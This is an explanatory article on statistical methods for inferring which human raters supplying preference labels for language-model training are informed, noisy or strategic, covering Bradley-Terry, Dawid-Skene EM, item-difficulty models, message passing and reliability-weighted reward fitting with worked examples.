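# Inferring which human feedback providers are actually informed

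## What human raters supply and why it matters which of them are informed

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them partly on human judgments. Usually a person, called a rater, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. This choice is called a preference label. Some raters know the subject, some guess, and some report whatever serves their own interests. The developer sees only the labels, and has to work out from them, and any other evidence it can gather, whose judgments to trust.

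### From a comparison to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the standard pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on prompts paired with good answers. Next they collect preference labels and use them to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number for quality. Then they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The labels come from comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

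Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how scores turn into labels. Most developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to every score does not change the probabilities, so comparisons can determine the gap between two responses' scores but not their absolute level. Training searches for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and fits the language model itself to the same formula.

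The formula has no term for the rater, so a specialist's label affects the scores as much as a label from someone clicking through a queue.

Developers buy many of these labels from vendors. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the method, describes weekly deliveries over about six weeks and a price near $500,000 for a smaller contract. It also notes that, as of 2026, no developer had released an open model with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Most public evidence about raters therefore comes from research datasets, and the leading companies' raters may be better or worse than the raters in those datasets.

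### Informed, noisy and strategic raters

Liu and colleagues give an example that compares two answers to the question of who the South African president is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The other is Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that political positions can change. Three people might label this pair.

Raters are informed when their labels carry information about the quantity the developer wants to learn. For example, an informed rater follows South African politics and picks Ramaphosa. A noisy rater picks at random, either because they have no idea who the president is or because they have reached the end of a long shift. A strategic rater chooses a report for its effect on pay, reputation or the trained model. Such a rater might know that Ramaphosa is right but pick Zuma, because they earn a bonus for matching colleagues and expect most of them to like the short, confident answer.

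Each rater submits a single click, and half the time a noisy rater's click is the same as an informed rater's. A rater's category can also change with the subject, so a nurse may be informed about drug doses and noisy about computer code. Raters can also choose to be careless. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models raters who weigh the effort of careful work against the pay and settle on a level of quality. The paper contrasts them with the raters in Hao and Duan's earlier work, who misreport to pull the developer's overall result towards their own views.

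### Why there is often no answer key

A developer who had a list of correct answers could grade the raters' work against it. Automatic checks often supply these answers in mathematics and competitive programming. In other areas, developers often lack ground truth, meaning correct answers known independently of the raters.

Sometimes there is no correct answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, whose pace and plot nobody can verify. In a test reported in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of raters agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive 56.0% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from coin flips. Lambert points out that even on factual prompts, the chosen response only has to beat the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

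In other cases an answer exists but is too expensive to obtain. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had professionals compare pieces of work from their own occupations, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Liu and colleagues conclude that a company that can afford to have experts recheck a few hundred labels per rater can afford to hire the experts as raters, but would then need someone to assess the experts.

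The developer may also lack the knowledge to check raters' work. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference drew on more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, and covers 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages. A company that needs an outside Korean speaker to judge Korean responses cannot easily check that speaker's judgments. It also cannot assume that the people it hires are informed. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) observes that human raters may not be experts in every type of mathematics and coding problem.

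### A coin-flip model of effort

The simplest useful description of a rater has one number in it. In the model that Liu and colleagues propose, a rater judges each item carefully with probability η (the Greek letter eta) and otherwise flips a coin. A careful judgment favours response A with probability q, the share of the whole population that prefers A. The chance that the rater reports A is then

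ηq + (1 − η)/2

On a clear-cut item, where everyone who looks properly prefers A, q equals 1 and the rater is right with probability (1 + η)/2. A rater who is careful on 80% of items (η = 0.8) is right 90% of the time, and one who is careful on only 20% is still right 60% of the time, even though four in five of their labels are coin flips. On an evenly split item, q is 1/2 and the rater reports A with probability 1/2 whatever the value of η, so we can't infer effort from labels on these items.

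The model gives a rater the same η on every item, so it cannot represent a nurse who judges doses well but code badly. It also cannot represent a rater who is careful but consistently wrong, because it never puts accuracy on a clear-cut item below 50%.

### What knowing the reliabilities would be worth

Suppose several raters label the same item and the developer somehow knows how accurate each of them is. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, restate the answer that Nitzan and Paroush gave in 1982. If the raters err independently and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the rule with the fewest errors is a weighted vote in which a rater of accuracy p gets the weight

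log(p / (1 − p))

A rater's vote is weighted by the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right. By Bayes' rule, a vote from a rater of accuracy p multiplies the odds on the chosen answer by p/(1 − p), and logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum. A rater who guesses at random gets weight zero. A rater who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the opposite answer.

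Take three raters with accuracies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, which on clear-cut items means careful 80%, 20% and 20% of the time. A plain majority is right in the following cases:

- all three are right (32.4%);
- the strong rater and exactly one weak rater are right (43.2%);
- the strong rater is wrong and both weak ones are right (3.6%).

With equal weights, the three raters' majority vote is right 79.2% of the time. The optimal weights are 2.20 for the strong rater and 0.41 for each weak one. The two weak raters' weights total only 0.81, so the weighted vote always follows the strong rater and is right 90% of the time. Giving the weak raters equal weight therefore more than doubles the error rate, from 10% to 20.8%.

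The weak labels still carry some information. The odds that the strong rater is right drop from 9:1 to 4:1 when both weak raters disagree with it, and rise to about 20:1 when both agree. Six weak raters would all have to disagree with the strong one to outweigh it. An equally weighted vote of weak raters alone would need about forty of them to reach 90% accuracy.

Weighting raters improves on a plain majority only when their accuracies differ. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), which derives the same weights for combining the answers of language models, also proves that a plain majority is the best rule when everyone is equally accurate. Berend and Kontorovich consider independence the only truly restrictive assumption. For a developer, the more immediate problem is that the raters' accuracies are unknown and have to be estimated from the labels themselves or from extra checks.

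### How much raters disagree

In recent studies, raters often disagreed on preference tasks, even when they were specialists. The professionals recruited by Patwardhan and colleagues agreed with one another 71% of the time. In *SocialArena* (2026), three raters independently chose one of four labels for each item. All three agreed on 39.18% of items, compared with 6.25% expected from random guessing, and all three differed on 8.29%, compared with 37.50%. These raters were therefore plainly reacting to something in the responses.

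Raters also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called their choice "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is tiny, but this difference is what one would expect if weak preferences are close to random.

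Published agreement scores can be far higher than this, and much of the gap comes from how the data were cleaned. Agreement is commonly measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference. They collected three to five labels per item, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded items on which even those three were far apart. With such filtering, the preference labels in the older HelpSteer2 collection reach 0.878. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, kept the discarded material, derived preferences from the raters' separate helpfulness scores, and got 0.389. The two calculations use different rating scales, so filtering doesn't account for the whole difference, but the scales alone probably don't explain so wide a gap. They also found that raters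 diverged on 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, another public dataset.

Two raters can differ without either being mistaken, so none of these numbers is an error rate. Papers most often put the share of wrong labels in a typical dataset at 20% to 40%. That figure comes from work done in 2024 and earlier, and newer papers tend to repeat it without measuring it again.

### What wrong labels do to a trained model

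Because nobody knows the true noise rate, researchers add their own noise. They reverse a fixed share of the labels in a preference dataset at random, train on the result and measure how much worse the model gets. In the coin-flip model, reversing 20% of labels has the same effect as replacing perfectly careful raters with raters who are careful 60% of the time.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, reversed some of the labels in a set of about 20,000 comparisons and used them to train a small open model. They compared each trained model with one trained by ordinary DPO on the unreversed labels, so a 50% win rate means the reversals did no harm. The win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels reversed, 41.7% with 20%, and 34.5% with 30%. In the three-rater example, switching from a plain majority to the right weights cut wrong labels from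 about 21% to 10%. That is roughly the difference between the 20% and 10% conditions in this experiment, where the win rate differed by about four points.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, found losses of the same kind on a dialogue dataset from Anthropic. DPO's win rate against the same models before preference training was 85.4% with no labels reversed, 80.4% with 20% reversed and 69.8% with 40% reversed. They also tested reward models by using each one to pick the best of 20 responses. For the smaller of their two base models, the chosen response beat the model's default output 63.4% of the time with no added noise and 43.9% with 40% of labels reversed. At that noise level, selecting with the reward model was, on balance, worse than not selecting. The original dataset already contained errors, so even the results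 with no labels reversed come from noisy data.

Purely random errors should in principle do little harm. Wang and colleagues show that they pull every predicted preference towards 50% but leave the better response ahead, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. In practice they do damage because training pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently gets most wrong, and mislabelled pairs are often among them. Errors that follow a pattern are worse. When Luo and colleagues tied the reversals in a simulation to a feature unrelated to the true preference, the errors also biased what DPO learned to prefer. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) likewise reports that standard DPO deteriorates rapidly when the chance of a reversal depends on the item. A strategic rater, or a crowd of raters with the same blind spot, produces patterned errors.

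In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent human raters from existing data and recomputed which prompts the majority considered harmful. The verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. Many verdicts therefore depend on which raters are counted, though this does not establish that the new verdicts are correct.

Training can recover some of the loss without any information about the raters. The method of Luo and colleagues lowers the weight of individual labels that the half-trained model strongly contradicts. Its win rate stayed between 53% and 55% at every level of added noise, even though at most half of the labels it flagged had been reversed. They also prove a limit on how reliably one can tell whether a single label is faithful or reversed. If the true score difference between two responses is known to be d, and the label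 is equally likely to be faithful or reversed, the best possible guess is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)). That is 27% when the responses are one point apart and 12% when they are two points apart. Several hundred labels from the same rater provide much more evidence than a single label does.

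## Estimating each rater's accuracy from agreement alone

A developer without an answer key can still count how often any two raters agree. Informed raters agree with one another more often than guessers do, because they tend to choose the correct answer. With three or more raters, and a few assumptions about how they err, the developer can work out each rater's accuracy from these agreement rates.

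### Three raters and three agreement rates

Suppose each item has two possible answers and rater i is right with probability p_i, whichever answer is correct. Let b_i = 2p_i − 1. A perfect rater has b = 1, a guesser has b = 0, and a rater who is always wrong has b = −1. In the coin-flip model of effort, b on clear-cut items equals η, the share of items the rater judges carefully.

Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they err independently, the probability of agreement is

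p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j) = (1 + b_i b_j)/2

Take three raters with accuracies 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, so that their b values are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Raters 1 and 2 agree on 66% of items, raters 1 and 3 on 58%, and raters 2 and 3 on 54%. The developer sees only these three percentages. Doubling each one and subtracting 1 gives three products:

b_1 b_2 = 0.32, b_1 b_3 = 0.16, b_2 b_3 = 0.08

Multiplying 0.32 by 0.16 and dividing by 0.08 cancels b_2 and b_3 and leaves b_1² = 0.64. So b_1 is 0.8, and rater 1 is right 90% of the time. Dividing 0.32 and 0.16 by 0.8 then gives b_2 = 0.4 and b_3 = 0.2.

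However, b_1 = −0.8 also squares to 0.64. Reversing all three signs leaves the products unchanged, so raters with accuracies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 would produce the same agreement rates. More labels don't help, because any given pattern of labels is equally likely with either set of signs. The developer has to assume that the raters are, on the whole, better than chance. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, suggest justifying this assumption by defining the correct answer as whatever most of the crowd would say. The assumption then holds automatically, but the developer learns what the crowd believes, including its misconceptions.

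*A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) proves that the solution is unique if at least three raters have a nonzero b and the b values of all the raters add up to more than zero. Two informative raters are too few because their agreement rate determines only the product of their b values. An agreement rate of 66% fits accuracies of 90% and 70%, but it also fits accuracies of 100% and 66%.

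In practice, agreement rates are measured on a limited number of items, and sampling error can distort the accuracy estimates when some raters are weak. The estimate for rater 1 involves dividing by 0.08, the product for the two weaker raters. With 1,000 shared items, that product has a standard error of about 0.03, and a value one standard error too low would put b_1 above its maximum possible value of 1. With 10,000 items, the standard error is 0.01, and a value one standard error too low only moves rater 1's estimated accuracy from 90% to 93%. To limit this error, Bonald and Combes use a method they call triangular estimation, which compares each rater with the two other raters whose labels are most strongly correlated with each other.

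### The Dawid-Skene model

A single accuracy score doesn't show which kinds of mistakes a rater makes. Suppose a cautious rater, sorting responses into harmful and harmless, flags 95% of the harmful ones but also 40% of the harmless ones. A "harmful" label from this rater is weak evidence, since it multiplies the odds of harm by only 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, while a "harmless" label is strong evidence, multiplying the odds of harmlessness by 0.60/0.05, or 12.

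The standard model for such raters comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979). The paper estimates the error rates of people who compile patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. Its model gives each rater a table called a confusion matrix, where the entry π_i(g, h) is the probability that rater i reports h when the correct answer is g. The model also includes w(g), the share of items whose correct answer is g.

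If x_ij is the label that rater i gave to item j, the probability of all the observed labels is

L = ∏_j Σ_g w(g) ∏_i π_i(g, x_ij)

The product inside the sum runs over the raters who labelled item j and gives the probability of their labels if the correct answer is g. The sum covers every possible correct answer. The developer looks for the tables and shares that maximize L.

If the developer knew the answers, they could fill in the tables by counting. If they knew the tables, they could work out the answers with Bayes' rule. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts from a rough guess at the answers and alternates between the two calculations.

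In the expectation step, it calculates the probability T_j(g) that g is the correct answer to item j, given the current tables:

T_j(g) = w(g) ∏_i π_i(g, x_ij) / Σ_h w(h) ∏_i π_i(h, x_ij)

In the maximization step, it recounts each rater's record, with each item counting towards each possible answer in proportion to that answer's probability:

π_i(g, h) = (sum of T_j(g) over items that rater i labelled h) / (sum of T_j(g) over all items that rater i labelled)

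The new w(g) is the average of T_j(g) over all items. When there are two equally common answers and each rater has a single accuracy, the expectation step reduces to the weighted vote with weights log(p/(1 − p)).

### One iteration by hand

Four raters label seven items A or B. The starting guess for each item is the share of raters who chose A.

| Item | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Starting probability of A | After one iteration |
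|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 2 | A | A | A | B | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 3 | A | A | B | A | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 4 | A | A | B | B | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 5 | B | B | B | A | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 6 | B | B | A | B | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 7 | B | B | B | B | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The maximization step comes first. The starting probabilities of A add up to 3.5, so the items count as 3.5 A-items and 3.5 B-items. Ann labelled items 1 to 4 as A, and their probabilities of A add up to 3, so her estimated chance of recognizing an A-item is 3/3.5, or 6/7. Their probabilities of B add up to 1, so her estimated chance of calling a B-item A is 1/3.5, or 2/7. Ben gave the same labels and gets the same table. Cal chose A on items 1, 2 and 6, whose probabilities of A add up to 2, so his estimated chance is 4/7 of recognizing an A-item and 2/7 of calling a B-item A. Dee's table matches Cal's.

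The expectation step comes next. On item 4, Ann and Ben chose A while Cal and Dee chose B, so a majority vote is tied. If the correct answer is A, the chance of these labels is 6/7 × 6/7 × 3/7 × 3/7 = 324/2401. If it is B, the chance is 2/7 × 2/7 × 5/7 × 5/7 = 100/2401. Both answers are equally common so far, so the probability of A is 324/424, or 76%. A second iteration raises it to about 97%.

The algorithm breaks the tie in favour of Ann and Ben because they agreed with the majority on every other item, while Cal and Dee each disagreed with it twice. But if Ben had copied Ann's answers, the table would be the same, and the algorithm would assign the same confidence to their answer.

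Dawid and Skene describe EM as "slow but sure". It never lowers L from one round to the next, but it can stop at a local maximum, so the starting guess matters.

### Adding the difficulty of items

The basic model gives a rater the same chance of error on every item with the same correct answer. A specialist who receives all the hard prompts therefore looks worse than a beginner who receives the easy ones. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, address this with a model called GLAD, in which

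P(rater i is right on item j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_i c_j))

Here a_i is the rater's ability and c_j is a positive number that is larger for clearer items. A rater of ability 2 is right 88% of the time when c is 1, 73% when c is 0.5, and 55% when c is 0.1. A rater with negative ability tends to give the wrong answer, so their label is evidence for the opposite answer. EM still works, but the maximization step needs a numerical search because these parameters can't be calculated by simple counting.

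To test whether modelling difficulty helps, Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 raters and 1,000 images, half of them hard. On hard images, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the images wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid-Skene and 11.2% for majority vote. These error rates make sense only if bad raters outnumbered good ones by about 25 to 1. The paper gives the reverse ratio, but a majority vote of mostly good raters would almost never be wrong.

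In GLAD, a hard item pulls the accuracy of every rater with positive ability towards 50% but never below it. Some models from item response theory, the statistics of school and aptitude tests, subtract difficulty from ability, so a weak rater can do worse than chance on a hard item, as happens when the wrong response is more attractive. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends Dawid-Skene with three properties of each item: its difficulty, how sharply it separates good raters from bad ones, and how easy it is to guess.

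In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) fitted test-theory models to six datasets with and without the correct answers. The two sets of estimates were highly correlated on most datasets, so much of what could be learned about raters and items with an answer key could be recovered from the labels alone. Recovery seemed to get harder as the models gained parameters, all of which had to be estimated from the same labels. The models' accuracy at inferring the correct labels varied less across datasets than that of most alternatives, but it wasn't always the highest.

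### Message passing and better starting points

Karger and colleagues replace EM with a simpler back-and-forth between items and raters. Code the two answers as +1 and −1, and let A_ij be rater i's label on item j. Each round makes two updates:

x(j→i) = sum of A_kj × y(k→j) over the other raters k who labelled item j

y(i→j) = sum of A_im × x(m→i) over the other items m that rater i labelled

The number x(j→i) is a weighted vote on item j that leaves out rater i, so that raters don't get credit for agreeing with themselves. The number y(i→j) measures how well rater i's labels on other items match such votes. After the last round, the developer takes a vote on each item, weighting the labels by the y values.

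Let Q be the average of b² over the crowd. If 30% of raters are perfect and the rest guess, Q is 0.3. Karger and colleagues prove that, to reach a given error rate, message passing needs a number of labels per item proportional to 1/Q, provided each rater labels enough items. They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Majority vote can need a number proportional to 1/Q². If Q falls to a tenth of its value, message passing therefore needs ten times as many labels, while majority vote can need a hundred times as many.

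*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proved convergence rates for a version of the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which had worked well for decades without such a guarantee. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, then removed EM's dependence on a lucky starting guess. They split the raters at random into three groups and average the labels within each group. They calculate a confusion matrix for each group from the correlations among the three averages, much as the three-rater calculation recovers b. To get a first estimate of each rater's own matrix, they compare the rater with a group that the rater doesn't belong to. They then run EM from these estimates.

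With enough raters and items, they prove that a single round of EM is then sufficient to get every item right with high probability. The squared error of rater i's estimated error rates on items with correct answer g is at most proportional to

log(mk/δ) / N_ig

where m is the number of raters, k is the number of possible answers, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and N_ig is roughly the number of items with correct answer g that rater i has labelled. No method can do better than 1/N_ig, apart from a constant factor. In practice the careful start made little difference. On five real datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that EM started from a majority vote came within about one percentage point of their own method, and on two of the five it did slightly better.

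### What has to be true

The basic Dawid-Skene estimates are trustworthy under the following conditions, in addition to raters being better than chance on the whole:

- Each item has exactly one correct answer. If raters disagree because their tastes differ, the model counts the minority taste as error.
- Once the correct answer is fixed, one rater's mistake says nothing about another's. As Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, point out, raters who take their answers from similar language models break this condition.
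- A rater's confusion matrix stays the same from item to item, so the rater doesn't tire, learn or move between subjects they know and subjects they don't.
- Raters share enough items for the developer to measure how often they agree.

Differences in item difficulty also break the independence condition, even when raters never communicate, because everyone makes more mistakes on the same hard items. Difficulty models address this by requiring raters' answers to be independent only given both the correct answer and the item's difficulty.

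Overlap depends on how the developer assigns the work. If each item gets only one label, the dataset contains no agreement rates. The three-rater calculation requires each pair in the trio to share items, but not every trio in the workforce has to meet this requirement. Once the developer knows b for one informative rater, dividing by it gives b for anyone who shares enough items with that rater. The developer can therefore start with one trio that shares enough items and estimate b for a large workforce through a chain of shared items, though errors accumulate along the chain.

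The better-than-chance condition can also hold too weakly to be useful. In a simulation by Bonald and Combes, two raters were right 95% of the time, two were wrong 95% of the time, and the other 46 were barely better than chance. Only the answers from those 46 could show which pair to trust. Ten rounds of EM from a spectral start got 40.4% of items wrong, while a developer who knew every rater's accuracy would have got 18.1% wrong. Triangular estimation came close to that limit, with 19.2% wrong.

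Versions of these models for pairwise comparisons replace the single correct answer with a difference in scores between two responses.

### How many labels each rater must supply

The number of labels needed from each rater depends on whether the developer wants good answers or a reliable estimate of an individual rater's accuracy. Good answers need few labels per rater, because small errors in the estimates for many raters partly cancel when the developer combines their labels. Karger and colleagues' result requires each rater to label at least 1 + 1/Q items, about four or five when Q is 0.3.

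However, message passing should overtake majority vote only once (L − 1)(R − 1)Q² exceeds 1, where L is the number of labels per item and R is the number of items each rater labels. Below that point, extra rounds of message passing made the results worse, and Karger and colleagues saw similar behaviour with EM. They tested the rule by having 28 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, compare colours on 50 items. Q was about 0.175, so the crossover should have come at about five labels per item, but it came at about eight.

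Estimating one rater's accuracy takes many labels, even with a complete answer key. If a rater is right 60% of the time, 100 labels give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of about five points, which is barely enough to distinguish that rater from someone guessing. With 400 labels, the standard error falls to about 2.5 points. Estimating a confusion matrix takes even more labels, because each row is estimated only from items with the same correct answer. If 10% of items are harmful, 100 labels cover only about ten harmful items, and the standard error for a rater who catches 80% of them is about 13 points.

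Those figures assume an answer key. If the developer can only compare a rater with a colleague who is right 70% of the time, they need about six times as many labels for the same precision, even if they know that 70% figure exactly. Comparing the rater with more colleagues, and more accurate ones, reduces that number. Bonald and Combes show that, in general, the number of items required grows with 1/(s²a⁴), where s is the share of items that each rater labels and a measures the strength of the best available comparison pair. Halving s quadruples the requirement, because two raters then share only a quarter as many items, and halving a multiplies it by sixteen.

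In their tests on real data, Bonald and Combes dropped raters who had given fewer than ten labels. When they kept these raters in, none of the algorithms consistently matched a plain majority vote. Karger and colleagues designed their method for anonymous workers who do one batch and don't return, but a developer whose vendor keeps the same raters for weeks can collect hundreds of labels from each.

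### Comparisons with majority vote

Majority vote fails badly when a few raters are informed and many are guessing. In another simulation by Bonald and Combes, 50 raters each labelled about a quarter of the items. One rater was perfect, two were right 97.5% of the time, and 47 guessed. Majority vote got 41.9% of items wrong. Triangular estimation got 21.9% wrong, the same as a weighted vote that used the true accuracies. Most of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because about 42% of items had no label from any of the three informed raters.

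Real crowds are less extreme. In 2014, Zhang and colleagues compared methods on datasets with known correct answers. The Dawid-Skene column shows results for EM started from a majority vote, and the message-passing column shows results for Karger and colleagues' method.

| Task | Labels per item | Majority vote, % wrong | Dawid-Skene, % wrong | Message passing, % wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 39 | 24.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
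| Whether one sentence implies another | 10 | 10.3 | 7.1 | 39.8 |
| Document quality | 4.6 | 34.9 | 30.0 | 52.0 |
| Dog breeds | 9.1 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 31.7 |
| Relevance of search results | 5.8 | 26.9 | 15.7 | 42.9 |

Dawid-Skene beat majority vote on all five tasks, by 3 to 13 percentage points. Message passing, despite its optimality proof, did far worse than majority vote on four of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to idealized assumptions that real data don't meet. The proof requires the developer to assign items to raters at random in equal batches, but real raters often choose how many items to rate.

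Bonald and Combes reached a less favourable conclusion from six datasets, four of which overlap with these. They found that algorithms clearly beat majority vote only on bird species and search relevance. On the sentence-implication task, majority vote got 10% wrong, EM from a spectral start got 16% wrong after ten rounds, and triangular estimation got 38% wrong. Zhang and colleagues had reported 7.1% for EM on the same 8,000 labels, from both of their starting points. Since both starts gave the same figure, EM's higher error in the later test more likely came from some detail of its implementation than from its starting point. Either way, EM's error was 7% in one test and 16% in another on the same data, so a developer needs to check the method before relying on it.

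A gain in label quality produces a smaller gain in the model trained on those labels. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) used simulated raters to label products, then trained classifiers on the combined labels. With three to seven votes per item, Dawid-Skene raised the F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 100) of the stronger type of classifier by 1.2 to 1.8 points over majority vote. A simpler type of classifier gained less than one point, because label noise wasn't what limited its performance.

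Estimating each rater's accuracy sometimes can't improve on majority vote. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) prove this for an odd number of raters who share the same error rate e on questions with two answers. Majority vote then matches the best possible rule on every item exactly when the share of items with each correct answer lies between e and 1 − e. If raters err 20% of the time and 5% of responses are harmful, the condition fails. Two "harmful" votes out of three raise the odds of harm only from 1 to 19 to 4 to 19, so the best guess is still "harmless". For preference labels, developers can shuffle the order of the two responses so that each position holds the better one half the time. The condition then holds for any error rate below 50%.

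## Estimating reliability while learning a reward model

The basic Dawid-Skene model treats every comparison as a separate question with one correct answer, so it needs several raters to label the same pair. It also counts a mistake between two nearly equal responses as heavily as a mistake between a good response and a terrible one. Estimating reliability while fitting the reward model can avoid both problems. The reward model predicts how far apart two responses are in quality, so the developer can check a rater's labels against those predictions, even on pairs that nobody else has labelled.

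### Adding reliability to the Bradley-Terry formula

Write σ(z) for 1/(1 + exp(−z)), r_w for the score of the response that the rater chose, and r_l for the score of the one they rejected. The most common extension of the Bradley-Terry formula gives each rater s a number β_s (beta) and sets

P(rater s prefers w to l) = σ(β_s(r_w − r_l))

This is the Boltzmann form. An informed rater has a β near 1 and follows the original formula. A guesser has a β of 0 and is equally likely to pick either response, whatever their scores. A rater with a negative β tends to pick the worse response, perhaps because they misread the instructions.

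Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed a different extension called Crowd-BT, which mixes a correct rater with an inverted one:

P(rater s prefers w to l) = p_s σ(r_w − r_l) + (1 − p_s) σ(r_l − r_w)

Here p_s is the probability that the rater reports the true preference instead of its reverse. It is 1 for a perfect rater, 0.5 for a guesser and 0 for one who always reports the reverse. This is the coin-flip model of effort in different notation. A rater who is careful on half the items and guesses on the rest has a p_s of 0.75.

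The two forms disagree about which mistakes an imperfect rater makes. The table shows how often two such raters pick the better response.

| Reward difference | Boltzmann, β = 0.5 | Crowd-BT, p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 82% | 73% |
| 6 | 95% | 75% |

The two raters look the same on close pairs, but on clear pairs the Boltzmann rater is almost always right, while the Crowd-BT rater still gets a quarter wrong. The Boltzmann form fits someone who misses fine distinctions but notices a terrible answer, and Crowd-BT fits someone who sometimes clicks without reading.

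### Fixing the scale and the sign

In the Boltzmann form, the label probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward difference. A rater with a β of 1 judging a difference of 1 picks the better response 73% of the time, and so does a rater with a β of 0.5 judging a difference of 2. Doubling every reward and halving every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no amount of data can distinguish a workforce that is uniformly half as discerning from a sharper one judging responses half as far apart in quality.

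The developer has to fix the scale by convention, for example by requiring the rewards to have a standard spread. β then ranks the raters within one dataset, but a β of 0.6 may not mean the same thing in another. Crowd-BT avoids this problem in principle, because a rater's success rate on very clear pairs levels off at p_s whatever the scale of the rewards.

Both forms have the same sign ambiguity as agreement rates, because reversing all the rewards and all the raters leaves the probabilities unchanged. The ambiguity does more harm here, since a language model trained on reversed rewards learns to produce the responses people like least. Chen and colleagues suggest starting the search with every p_s at 1 if the average rater does better than guessing, and using known-answer questions to set the starting values only if bad raters are common.

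### The BoRaEM algorithm

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fits the Boltzmann form with an expectation-maximization algorithm called BoRaEM. The rewards and β values are multiplied together inside σ, so there is no direct formula for the best estimates. BoRaEM therefore attaches a hidden number, drawn from a Pólya-Gamma distribution, to each comparison. Given these numbers, the log-likelihood is quadratic in the rewards when β is fixed and quadratic in β when the rewards are fixed, so each can be solved for exactly while the other is held fixed.

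The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Set every reward to 0 and every β to 0.8.
2. For each comparison i, calculate z_i = β_s(r_w − r_l) from the current estimates. Replace the hidden number with its expected value, κ_i = tanh(z_i/2)/(2z_i), or 1/4 if z_i is 0.
3. Alternate between two updates until they settle. With β fixed, solve a set of linear equations for the rewards, in which comparisons by raters with a β near 0 have almost no effect. With the rewards fixed, update each rater's β with the formula below.
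4. Shift the rewards so that they average zero, rescale them so that their root mean square is 1, and adjust every β to compensate.
5. Return to step 2 until the likelihood stops improving.

The update for a rater's β is

β_s = ½ Σ d_i / (Σ κ_i d_i² + 1)

where d_i is the current reward of the response the rater chose minus the reward of the one they rejected, and the sums cover all the rater's comparisons. The 1 in the denominator comes from a prior assumption that β values cluster around zero. It pulls raters with few labels towards zero and hardly affects those with many.

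Suppose two raters each judge four pairs with reward differences of 2, 1, 1 and 0.5, and both currently have a β of 1. Each makes one mistake, so both are 75% accurate. The first gets the closest pair wrong, so the d values are 2, 1, 1 and −0.5, and the new β is 1.75/2.285, or 0.77. The second gets the clearest pair wrong, so the d values are −2, 1, 1 and 0.5, and the new β is 0.25/2.285, or 0.11.

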